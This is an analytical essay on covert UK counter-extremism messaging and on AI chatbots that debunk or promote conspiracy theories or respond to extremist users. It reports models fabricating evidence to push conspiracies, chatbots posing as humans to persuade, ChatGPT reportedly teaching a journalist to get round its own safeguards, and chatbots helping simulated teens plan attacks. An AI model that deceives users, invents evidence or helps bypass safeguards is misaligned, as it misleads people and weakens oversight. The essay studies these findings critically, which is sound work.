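A defender could reply that the audience's distrust might be unfair. Suppose a town's residents distrust the health department so much that they ignore its accurate warning about lead in the water. A local doctor repeats the warning without saying where she got it, and they switch to bottled water. Strictly speaking, she fails the test, but few people would blame her, because the residents want to avoid lead and can have the water tested.

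That defense works fairly well for advice not to travel to a war zone, but badly for a campaign about what British Muslims think or how they should see themselves, because readers may not share the government's aim. They also had reason to distrust the source, since RICU belonged to Prevent, the program under which a teacher might report them to the police for their beliefs.

Undercover police work is a more serious problem for the test. A drug dealer would walk away if he knew his customer was a detective, yet most people accept some undercover work. They accept it partly because everyone knows the police do it, even if nobody knows which customer is the detective. So it seems fairer to ask whether the government could announce its general policy and still carry it out.

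The Home Office might say that RICU passes this easier version, because it had mentioned the unit in publications and in Parliament, and Parliament's intelligence and security committee supported the work. But admitting that a communications unit exists is much less than admitting what it does. An honest announcement would have said that the government was behind some of the Muslim charities and news pages people followed, and that it wouldn't say which. Readers would then have had reason to suspect all of them, including the many that had never dealt with the Home Office.

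EXIT-Deutschland's T-shirts do better, because their hidden message had to stay secret only until the first wash. The Redirect Method's ads fall in between, since a defector's story might be just as persuasive to a viewer who knew who had chosen it.

A government has the most trouble passing the publicity test when it sends officials into private groups under invented names to weaken the members' beliefs. For example, an official might join a chat group whose members think the state staged a terrorist attack, pretend to agree, and start to raise doubts after a few weeks. In his defense, he might use only true facts, and the members might never listen to anyone they knew was an official. But they would be listening to him because they mistook him for a friend. If they found him out, they would have real evidence that the government secretly manipulates people like them. They would also start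 to suspect any genuine member who had doubts, just when that person most needed someone to talk to.

The police may still have to infiltrate a group that is planning an attack, but they can collect evidence of a crime without trying to change anyone's mind.

### Whether the unit keeps to terrorism

Breakthrough described the overall aim of its work for RICU as promoting "a reconciled British Muslim identity". A Home Office source described a much narrower aim to the Guardian, saying "All we're trying to do is stop people becoming suicide bombers". The harm principle would give the unit a strong argument if it did only that. But most people who feel torn between being British and being Muslim are no danger to anybody, and how they settle the question isn't obviously the Home Office's business.

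The methods have also spread to new audiences, first moving from wartime Iraq to British towns, partly through the people RICU and Breakthrough employed. Middle East Eye reports that the government then used techniques developed under Prevent on the general British population, especially after terrorist attacks, through social media campaigns it had prepared in advance. Trying to prevent revenge attacks on Muslims after a bombing is a good aim, but the same campaign could also discourage people from asking whether the government had failed to stop the bomber. If they don't know the government is behind the campaign, they can't take its interests into account.

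In June 2026 the Mail on Sunday went further, claiming that RICU had written or heavily influenced the public statements of two families, one of a man murdered in Southampton and one of a man allegedly attacked in Belfast. RICU's aim was supposedly to avoid inflaming tensions after riots in both cities. Spiked's opinion piece *Is the government using grieving families to push pro-migration propaganda?* (2026) repeated the allegation. The claim rests on a single anonymous source, which isn't enough to believe it. A family in that position might also welcome help with a statement. But because the government has hidden its role before, its denials are less credible, and an innocent offer of help may be hard to tell from an attempt to control what a family says.

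Parliament has had difficulty learning what the unit does. In March 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish a RICU analysis that had reportedly linked *1984*, *Beowulf* and the television comedy *Yes, Minister* to the far right. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Research, Information and Communications Unit*, the minister described RICU's job as understanding and countering "terrorist and extremist ideologies", which can include non-violent ones. In November 2026 the Home Office was still answering questions about the unit, including one in Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens* about how many home visits it had made.

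Neil Basu, then Britain's most senior counter-terrorism police officer, supported Prevent but said in 2019 that it should be more transparent. The Home Office could take a modest step by naming each campaign, its contractor and its cost once the campaign has ended, without identifying speakers who might be in danger. Help for Syria stopped in 2016, but its Facebook page stayed up afterwards, with more than 56,000 likes, and those people could have been told the truth without disrupting the campaign. Officials who expected to explain a campaign in a year or two would also have a reason to reject any they couldn't defend.

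## Chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy beliefs

The Home Office hid its role in RICU's campaigns because it expected its audience to reject anything that openly came from the state. Experiments since 2024 suggest that many people will listen to open disagreement, at least when it comes from an AI chatbot with good evidence. The participants believed conspiracy theories, which explain important events as the secret work of powerful plotters. Probably few of them were extremists, but extremist movements rely on such theories. A man who believes the Great Replacement theory, for instance, has a reason to hate the people he thinks are behind immigration.

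### How the experiments work

Later experiments followed the design of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each participant describes a conspiracy theory he believes and the evidence that convinces him. An AI model summarizes this in one statement, and he rates his confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). He then exchanges three rounds of messages with a model instructed to talk him out of the belief, and rates the statement again. A control group chats with the model about something unrelated, to measure how much ratings change without persuasion.

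Costello and colleagues originally reported that dialogues with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent among 2,190 believers, and that the effect was still there two months later. In September 2026 they corrected their data, and the main analyses now cover 2,044 people, a number that appears to include the control group. The 20 percent estimate and the two-month result didn't change.

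A 20 percent reduction refers to how strongly people believe the theory, not to the share of people who stopped believing it. Someone who starts at 80 out of 100 and drops by a fifth ends at 64, so he still thinks the theory is more likely true than false.

### The antisemitism experiment

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested the method on antisemitic beliefs, which have survived for centuries and often go with a dislike of Jews. In January 2025 they surveyed 2,432 American adults, split roughly evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. About half (1,224) rated at least one of six antisemitic claims as more likely true than false. The claims included that the evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated and that Israeli operatives carried out the September 11 attacks.

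The researchers randomly divided these 1,224 people into three groups. The first group argued with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had told to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts rather than scolding. The second group talked to the model about working from home. The third group also talked to it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. Survey participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, and the third group could guess this as easily as the first.

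Belief fell by 13.1 points more among people who had the debunking dialogue than in the control group, and by 9.3 points more than among people who only read the warning. Calling a belief a dangerous conspiracy theory therefore reduced belief much less than rebutting it did. The average rating in the dialogue group fell from 82 to 67, which is still well above the midpoint of the scale.

An AI model has an advantage over a leaflet because it can respond to each person's reasons, and believers in the same theory give very different ones. Of the claims participants made in support of the Great Replacement theory, 60 percent were each made by only one person. Rand's *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues* gives examples of the model's replies. It told people who thought the Rothschild or Soros families manipulate world events that the Walmart heirs, Elon Musk and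 Jeff Bezos are all richer. It told people who doubted the Holocaust that the Nazis' own records document the killings. Some of its other arguments were weaker. For example, it pointed out that Jews make up less than 0.2 percent of the world's population, which hardly refutes a theory about a small secret group.

Participants also rated how favorably they saw Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100. The debunking dialogue made no significant difference to these ratings overall, but among the 266 people who started below 50, favorability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. This is the most interesting result for deradicalization because it suggests that correcting a false belief about a group can reduce hostility toward it without an appeal to empathy.

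It is less clear that the reduction in prejudice lasts, and the evidence so far is weak. A little over a month after the experiment, 896 of the participants answered a second survey. By the researchers' main measure, 49 percent of the change in belief remained, as did 53 percent of the change in favorability among people who had been unfavorable. This measure uses each person's change during the experiment to predict how far they are from their starting point a month later, so it doesn't directly compare people who had the dialogue with people who didn't. When Rabb and colleagues made that comparison, they found a lasting effect on belief but no significant effect on favorability. The group of initially unfavorable people was small, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

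The dialogue also changed beliefs less among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in the six theories overall, and among those who liked Jews least. People running a deradicalization program would most want to reach participants like these.

### Facts, friendliness and a single message

People might change their minds in these dialogues because the arguments are good, because they defer to a machine that seems neutral, or because they enjoy a patient, friendly conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people.

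In the first experiment, researchers removed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. When they told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. None of the other changes made a detectable difference, including telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them, halving the length of its replies, and presenting the conversation as a debate.

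In another version, participants heard beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. In the original study, researchers told participants they would talk to a neutral AI system, although it was instructed to persuade them. This mild deception now looks unnecessary. But each of these comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least about six or seven points, which is more than half of the effect, so being open about the purpose might still make the dialogue somewhat less effective.

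The second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2 and tested whether the conversation was needed. A full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and 23 percent of the people who started above the midpoint ended below it. A single message tailored to the person's stated reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, while a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 100 percent.

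A single message would be much easier to combine with something like the Redirect Method than a debate would, since most people who click on an ad leave quickly. But the model could tailor its message only because participants had already written down what they believed and why. Someone who searches for a neo-Nazi song hasn't told anyone his reasons, so a campaign would first have to get him to explain them.

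### Theories about recent shootings

The model can draw on decades of evidence about the Kennedy assassination, but much less is available just after an attack. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could still reduce conspiracy beliefs after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They started each experiment within a week of the shooting. The first included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the event, and the second 1,042.

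In both cases, the dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. It also lowered belief more than a list of 15 checked facts did. Hardly anyone knew anything about the motives of Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution.

That is good advice, but it was odd coming from this model, which had been instructed to argue against a conspiracy before anyone knew what had happened. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events could turn out to be real conspiracies. In that case, a model with these instructions would argue people out of a correct suspicion. The model can also get basic facts wrong. In 34 conversations, its replies stated that Kirk had not been murdered. Instructing the model to inform people about the evidence on both sides would be safer, and *Just the Facts* suggests that this might make it only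 slightly less persuasive, at least with older theories.

Participants in the Kirk study also answered questions about whether violence, threats and harassment by supporters of their own party could be justified. The dialogue had no effect on their answers. Average support was about 12 on a scale from 0 to 100 in both the debunking group and the control group, so it had little room to fall. The result can't show whether the dialogue would affect people who do support violence.

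### What is unknown about extremists

None of these experiments recruited members of extremist groups. The participants came from online survey panels and agreed to take part before they knew the study was about conspiracy theories. An extremist would first have to be willing to talk to the chatbot. Rabb and colleagues call this a central challenge. They suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, or using ads to send people to DebunkBot.com, the public version of their chatbot. Rand reports that the site has had more than 100,000 visitors, but many of them may just have been curious.

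An extremist who did visit might assume the chatbot was biased against him. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who saw a model as politically biased rated it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A neo-Nazi would probably expect bias from any chatbot that disagreed with him about Jews, especially if he knew the Anti-Defamation League had published a study of it.

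Exit Sweden's staff avoid arguing about ideology because neo-Nazi groups drill their members in the counterarguments. *Just the Facts* gives some reason to question this reasoning. People who had already heard many arguments against their belief, and people whose friends and family shared it, responded about as well as others. But hearing a relative dispute a conspiracy theory is very different from months of training in how to answer critics. Participants who thought the earlier counterarguments were weak also responded less, and a well-drilled neo-Nazi presumably thinks that about most of the arguments he has heard.

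Even a successful debate might not get someone out of an extremist movement. If Bjørgo is right that many people join for company and adopt the ideology later, a member could stop believing that Jews control the media and still spend every weekend with his friends in the movement. A chatbot can't find him a new apartment or protect him from those friends if he leaves.

An exit program could test whether the dialogues help by offering one to clients who want it, choosing at random who gets it first, and comparing how often the two groups contact their old comrades. EXIT-Deutschland takes on so few people that several programs would have to run the test together. The existing experiments support offering such a chatbot to people who are willing to talk to it, but they provide no evidence that it prevents violence.

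### Models that promote conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments false. The model had permission to lie in every experiment except the third. The table shows how many points belief moved on the 100-point scale.

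| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without a rule about accuracy, these models were roughly as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People also seemed unable to tell that something was wrong. In the first two experiments, they rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it refuted it, and considered it about equally unbiased in both roles.

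One participant was unsure whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and rated the idea at 49. After GPT-4o supplied some invented evidence, the rating rose to 99. The researchers then disclosed the deception and had the model correct its false claims, and the rating fell to 10. This case was extreme, but on average participants also believed the theory less after the corrections than they had at the start. That is reassuring about the ethics of the experiment, but it also suggests that a rating taken right after a conversation partly reflects the last argument the person heard, so the follow-up surveys deserve more weight.

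Some results suggested that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the last experiment, arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments in favor did little to make them more willing.

The rule about accuracy had a much bigger effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at refuting them. In roughly 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts selectively. For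 example, the CIA secretly experimented on people in the 1950s and 1960s, and mentioning this can make an unrelated accusation against the CIA sound more plausible than it is.

GPT-5.2 mostly didn't promote the theories even without such a rule. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. A company can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but users can't assume that every company has.

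These results weaken any argument that a chatbot must be doing good because it changes minds. People who talk to one need to know its instructions, or at least that it has to stick to accurate claims. An accuracy rule protects them only when there are facts to check, so it would help much less against a model designed to change their values.

### Whether the chatbot has to pass as human

Researchers can also use the chatbot experiments to partly test Breakthrough's case for secrecy, because they can keep the arguments the same and change only what people think they are talking to.

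In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a belief they held. Some had named a conspiracy theory, and others a different belief that most experts reject. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other beliefs by about 5, and what people were told made no significant difference to either. Only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI, but taking these suspicions into account didn't change the result.

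Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others were led to think it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the deception believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. People also thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI.

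The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the rest of that group may have been unusually trusting. But two reasons to take the result seriously are that the subject mattered personally to many participants and that people may have grown more suspicious of AI since Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment.

The openly labeled AI changed beliefs in both studies, so neither supports the claim that an AI has to hide what it is to persuade people. Ballot and colleagues' result supports only the weaker claim that hiding it can sometimes increase the effect. That gives people who run such a chatbot a motive to lie, but it doesn't justify lying, just as the prospect of more donations doesn't justify a charity inventing a famine.

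Both studies also tested only whether people knew they were talking to an AI. Neither tested Breakthrough's worry, which was about people knowing that the government was behind the message.

Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had said they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Afterwards they told everyone the truth and let them withdraw their data. They also instructed the model to admit it was an AI if asked. Members of an online forum would have none of these protections if someone ran the same model through accounts posing as ordinary members.

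Besides hiding who they are, someone using such an account could falsely claim that a militia had killed their brother, and readers would treat the story as evidence. One person with 50 accounts could also make a view look far more popular than it is, as RICU's campaigns may have done.

Rabb and colleagues worry that believers might see even an honest debunking chatbot as part of a plot to control what they think. They suggest being open about the chatbot's goals and instructions. If the chatbot were run through hidden accounts, believers' suspicion of a plot would be correct.

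## AI companies that detect and redirect extremist users

The people in the debunking experiments had agreed to take part in a study, but some users of AI products bring up extremist ideas in ordinary conversations without asking for help. A company can refuse to answer these users, close their accounts or report them to the police. A New Zealand firm hopes to add the option of offering them a counselor and a specialized chatbot.

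### ThroughLine

Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, runs ThroughLine from his home in rural New Zealand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to help users who seem to be at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. When a company's AI detects signs of a crisis, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available service nearby with human staff. Its network includes 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

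Taylor would like to add violent extremism. According to *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, the tool would probably combine referrals to mental health services with a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism. ThroughLine would build the chatbot with advice from the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France started after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in 2019. Governments and technology companies that join the Call promise to act against terrorist content online.

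As of Reuters' April 2026 report, ThroughLine was testing the technology and still in discussions with the Call, but had no release date. Taylor hadn't decided how the tool would follow up with users or whether it would alert the authorities to dangerous ones, but said he would consider the risk of provoking those users. An adviser to the Call hoped to offer the tool to gaming forum moderators and parents, which would be a rather different product from one inside ChatGPT.

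Reuters first reported, in a version carried by The Standard, that extremist ChatGPT users "will be directed" to this support, but later changed the wording to "could be directed in the future". The weaker wording fits the facts better, because none of the three companies told Reuters that it would use the tool.

Extremism doesn't fit ThroughLine's system as easily as self-harm does. People who tell a chatbot that they want to die often know that something is wrong and may be glad of a phone number, but someone who says that foreigners are invading his country may think the problem is with the country rather than with him. Crisis line responders may not know what to say to him, and specialist services like EXIT-Deutschland are small.

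Taylor's best argument for redirection is that people tell chatbots things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. If the chatbot shuts down the conversation instead, "no one knows that happened" and the user may still have no support.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,000 people in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

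OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to call the police. But OpenAI reported users only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it decided her account didn't show one. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it avoids reporting people too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns.

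Those are good reasons to be careful, and hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. To judge the old rule fairly, one would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI banned over similar conversations and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police announced her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Closing the first account also didn't alert anyone who might have helped her.

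Canada's government summoned OpenAI and threatened to regulate chatbots. On February 26, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister and promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. She added that under its new rules, OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today (MobileSyrup, 2026). The company will also notify police of threats that don't name a target or a time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

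Nobody can know whether a referral would have helped. Van Rootselaar had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks, childhood trauma and an interest in mass shooters, and the gaming platform Roblox had also banned her. None of this shows a clear ideology, so she would have been as hard to classify as the Southport killer. A chatbot built to discuss extremist ideas might have had little relevance to her, but a mental health service could at least have addressed what she was writing about.

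In September 2026, an American journalist reported that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). If she is right, ChatGPT failed to maintain its own safeguards, which is a simpler task than deciding which users to refer.

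### How chatbots respond to extremist talk

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). Two analysts talked to the chatbots about antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant ideas, posing as someone who was curious or aggrieved, someone already convinced, and someone who wanted to act. Each conversation ran for up to ten prompts, the first two of which were fixed. The analysts sorted the 1,800 replies by type and scored the risk in each from 1 to 5.

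The chatbot refuted the user or set a boundary in about half of the replies, and accepted what the user said without challenge in 19 percent. Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social media platform popular with the far right, was by far the worst, with 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes one that told a user worried about migrant crime to "Arm your household now."

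Among mainstream chatbots, about 1 reply in 30 was high-risk. Average risk in their conversations rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over ten prompts, and real conversations can be much longer. Companion chatbots, designed to act like friends, were more agreeable than most others. Nomi accepted the user's framing without challenge in 49 percent of replies and Replika in about 42 percent. Claude was the only model that consistently de-escalated.

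Dukić and colleagues mention 48 replies in which mainstream models encouraged extremism, but the numbers in their table add up to 25. The larger figure may include replies in which encouragement was a secondary feature.

The analysts sometimes disagreed about how much harm a reply could do, and in fewer than 100 of 1,800 cases they still disagreed after discussing it. In those cases they averaged their scores if these were low and only a point apart. It is harder to decide what a good reply looks like. The ISD distinguishes refuting a user from giving him counterarguments or several perspectives without taking a side. Mainstream models did the latter in 21 percent of replies about misogyny but only 7 percent of those about antisemitism, and the ISD treats this as a less firm stance. That criticism is fair when a user says that women deserve to be beaten, but several perspectives may be the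 right reply to one who complains that immigration has raised his rent.

The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, released in November 2026, tested 11 chatbots with simulated users. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that a panel of experts, some of whom had worked with people leaving violent extremism, checked whether the scenarios were realistic. In Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026), Mackenzie Rice of the foundation sets out three requirements. A chatbot should never endorse or introduce a grievance closely linked to violent extremism. It should refuse to give tactical information or glorify terrorism. It should also refer users to professional help if they show persistent distress, fantasize about mass violence, or say they intend to commit it or to harm themselves.

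Leading models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, almost never escalated a user's grievances. Smaller and open-source models did worse. But judges often disagreed about what counted as harm, so a chatbot failed a conversation if most of them failed it. Human and AI judges found the rule about referrals so hard to apply consistently that the foundation left it out of the pass rates. This matters for ThroughLine because if experts who can read a whole conversation at leisure don't agree on when a user needs a referral, software that has to decide during the conversation will probably make many debatable choices.

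The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) ran a larger study between August and October 2025, holding more than 25,000 chats with six models, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. In one test, researchers asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust and for talking points supporting it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. All six did worst at identifying and countering extremist material.

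The ADL also scores replies to anti-Zionist claims, a disputed category. Some of these claims clearly belong in such a test, including one on a magazine cover that Zionists carried out the September 11 attacks, for which many models wrote talking points. But anti-Zionism also includes the view, held by some Jews, that Israelis and Palestinians should share one state with equal rights. A score out of 100 doesn't show whether a model lost points for spreading a conspiracy theory or for treating a political opinion as an opinion.

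The table compares the ADL's scores with how often each model refuted the user in detail, or gave him guidance or sources of support, in the ISD's test.

| Model | Detailed refutation or support (ISD) | Score out of 100 (ADL) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 75% | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 72% | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 50 |
| Gemini | 51% | 49 |
| Llama | At most 22% | 31 |
| Grok | 76% | 21 |

The two tests roughly agree except about Grok, which comes first in one and last in the other. The tests may have used different versions of Grok. The ADL also asked models to work with documents and images. A model that argues well in conversation may still write whatever talking points a user requests. A company could truthfully advertise either result, so a single ranking isn't a good basis for trusting a chatbot with extremists.

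These tests measured what chatbots wrote and didn't follow real users, so they can't show whether a reply made anyone more or less likely to become violent.

### What a false flag costs

An example shows how many people a detection system could flag by mistake. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users a week, the figure OpenAI gave in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose also, using made-up figures, that 1 in 100,000 users is at risk of violent extremism, and that the company's software flags 90 percent of these people and 1 percent of everyone else.

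There would be 12,000 people at risk. The software would flag 10,800 of them and miss 1,200. It would also wrongly flag about 12 million other users, so only about 1 in every 1,100 flagged people would be at risk. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than 9 people in a million.

Human reviewers would help, but they would need about a million hours to spend five minutes on each flag. Even if they recognized every correct flag and dismissed 99 percent of the mistaken ones, 120,000 mistaken flags would remain, or 11 for every correct one. The company could also set a stricter threshold, but then it would miss more dangerous people.

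The harm would depend on what happens to the people the software flags. If they get a link to a helpline, most of the 12 million wrongly flagged can ignore it. A novelist writing about a terrorist might find it silly. A Muslim student who gets one after asking about a verse of the Qur'an might feel insulted, and he would learn that software was judging what he wrote. The bigger problem might be for the helplines, since 120,000 people would contact them if 1 percent of those wrongly flagged followed the link.

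An unrequested argument has greater drawbacks. If software mistook a user with lawful views on immigration for an extremist, the chatbot would try to change his politics. One such conversation may do little harm, but 12 million of them at one company, all pushing in the same direction, could shift public opinion. The debunking experiments suggest that chatbots are persuasive enough to make this a realistic worry.

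A mistaken police report can do serious damage. The police could hardly investigate millions of reports from one company, when Prevent gets only about 10,000 referrals a year. The same report could lead to an awkward visit in Canada and a long prison sentence in Saudi Arabia. ThroughLine's helplines cover 180 countries, so Taylor's most important undecided question is probably whether its new tool will alert the authorities.

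A company should therefore need much stronger evidence to call the police than to show a link. OpenAI's new reporting rule will probably catch more people like Van Rootselaar but also produce more mistaken reports. The rule may be worth it, but outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes how many reports it makes and how many are mistaken.

### Refusing, referring and persuading

A chatbot's refusal to help with violence is easy to justify. If a user asks which gun to take to a synagogue, the chatbot should refuse whether he is a terrorist or a novelist, and refusing would do a novelist little harm. The company therefore doesn't have to work out which he is.

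Many chatbots still fail at this. In tests described in TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. In December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Such safeguards could do a lot of good without changing anyone's beliefs.

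Offering a referral requires a judgment about the user but leaves the decision to him. The chatbot should tell him who runs the service and what will happen to anything he shares with it, and he should be able to decline and keep talking to the chatbot about other things. Facebook's offer of help to people who search for neo-Nazi groups works in a similar way. Dukić and colleagues also recommend referrals for users who pose no imminent threat, with human involvement and independent evaluation.

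Trying to change the user's mind requires a judgment about what he ought to believe. If he asks whether the Holocaust happened, the chatbot should tell him that it did, and give him the evidence if he doubts it. That answers his question honestly, even if it also changes his mind. But if software flags him as an extremist and the chatbot then steers every conversation toward more moderate opinions without telling him, he is in a value-change program even when he only asked for help with a cover letter.

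People who work with extremists are wary of using chatbots for this. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, reports early results from a TU Vienna project that held workshops and interviews with these practitioners. The participants all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They also warned against covert or pushy chatbots, which users might experience as manipulation or something close to surveillance. A user who discovered that a supposed person was a chatbot might never seek help again. Counselors have an interest in not being replaced, but they also know how easily a frightened client can lose trust.

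Some practitioners worried that chatbots would impose the values of the rich countries where companies build them. Practitioners in Germany described different kinds of far-right movement in the west and the east, and the field had no agreed threshold for intervening. Blasiak would limit chatbots to early, low-risk cases. This would keep them away from people they might make more dangerous, but in early cases a company also knows least about the user and is most likely to misjudge him. A chatbot for such cases should probably listen, offer to put the user in touch with a person, and argue only if the user wants to.

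### Who authorizes the companies

Parliament and public auditors can scrutinize Channel, but an AI company can set its own threshold for intervening, hire its own contractor and judge whether its own program works. Its users agreed in the terms of service not to use the chatbot for violence, which is very different from agreeing to let it try to change their opinions.

Governments belong to the Christchurch Call and civil society groups advise it, so it provides some outside involvement, but it isn't fully independent. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic joined in 2023. The Call's foundation now grades their chatbots, and the Call may also advise their contractor on a new chatbot. These ties don't show that the grades are too generous, but someone without such ties should evaluate any resulting tool.

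Governments can impose some accountability. Canada's Bill C-34 would regulate chatbots that companies offer to the public. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes this as probably the right approach but not enough by itself, because companies train the underlying models abroad, where Canada can't regulate them.

After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to work on transparency about its reports to the police, but it has since resisted some outside scrutiny. When British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to produce documents about the shooting, OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In November 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same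 free speech protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The chats are some of the best evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting rule worked, though they may contain private details about other people, and OpenAI is entitled to defend itself.

When a company closes a user's account, he knows about it and can complain. If it reports him to the police, he may not find out until they contact him. If it uses a chatbot to try to change his opinions without telling him, he can't appeal because he doesn't know the company has made a decision about him. The company could fix much of this by telling users when it has flagged them, having a person review every report to the police, and letting an outside body hear complaints. It would sometimes have to delay telling a user, such as while the police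 were trying to stop an attack.

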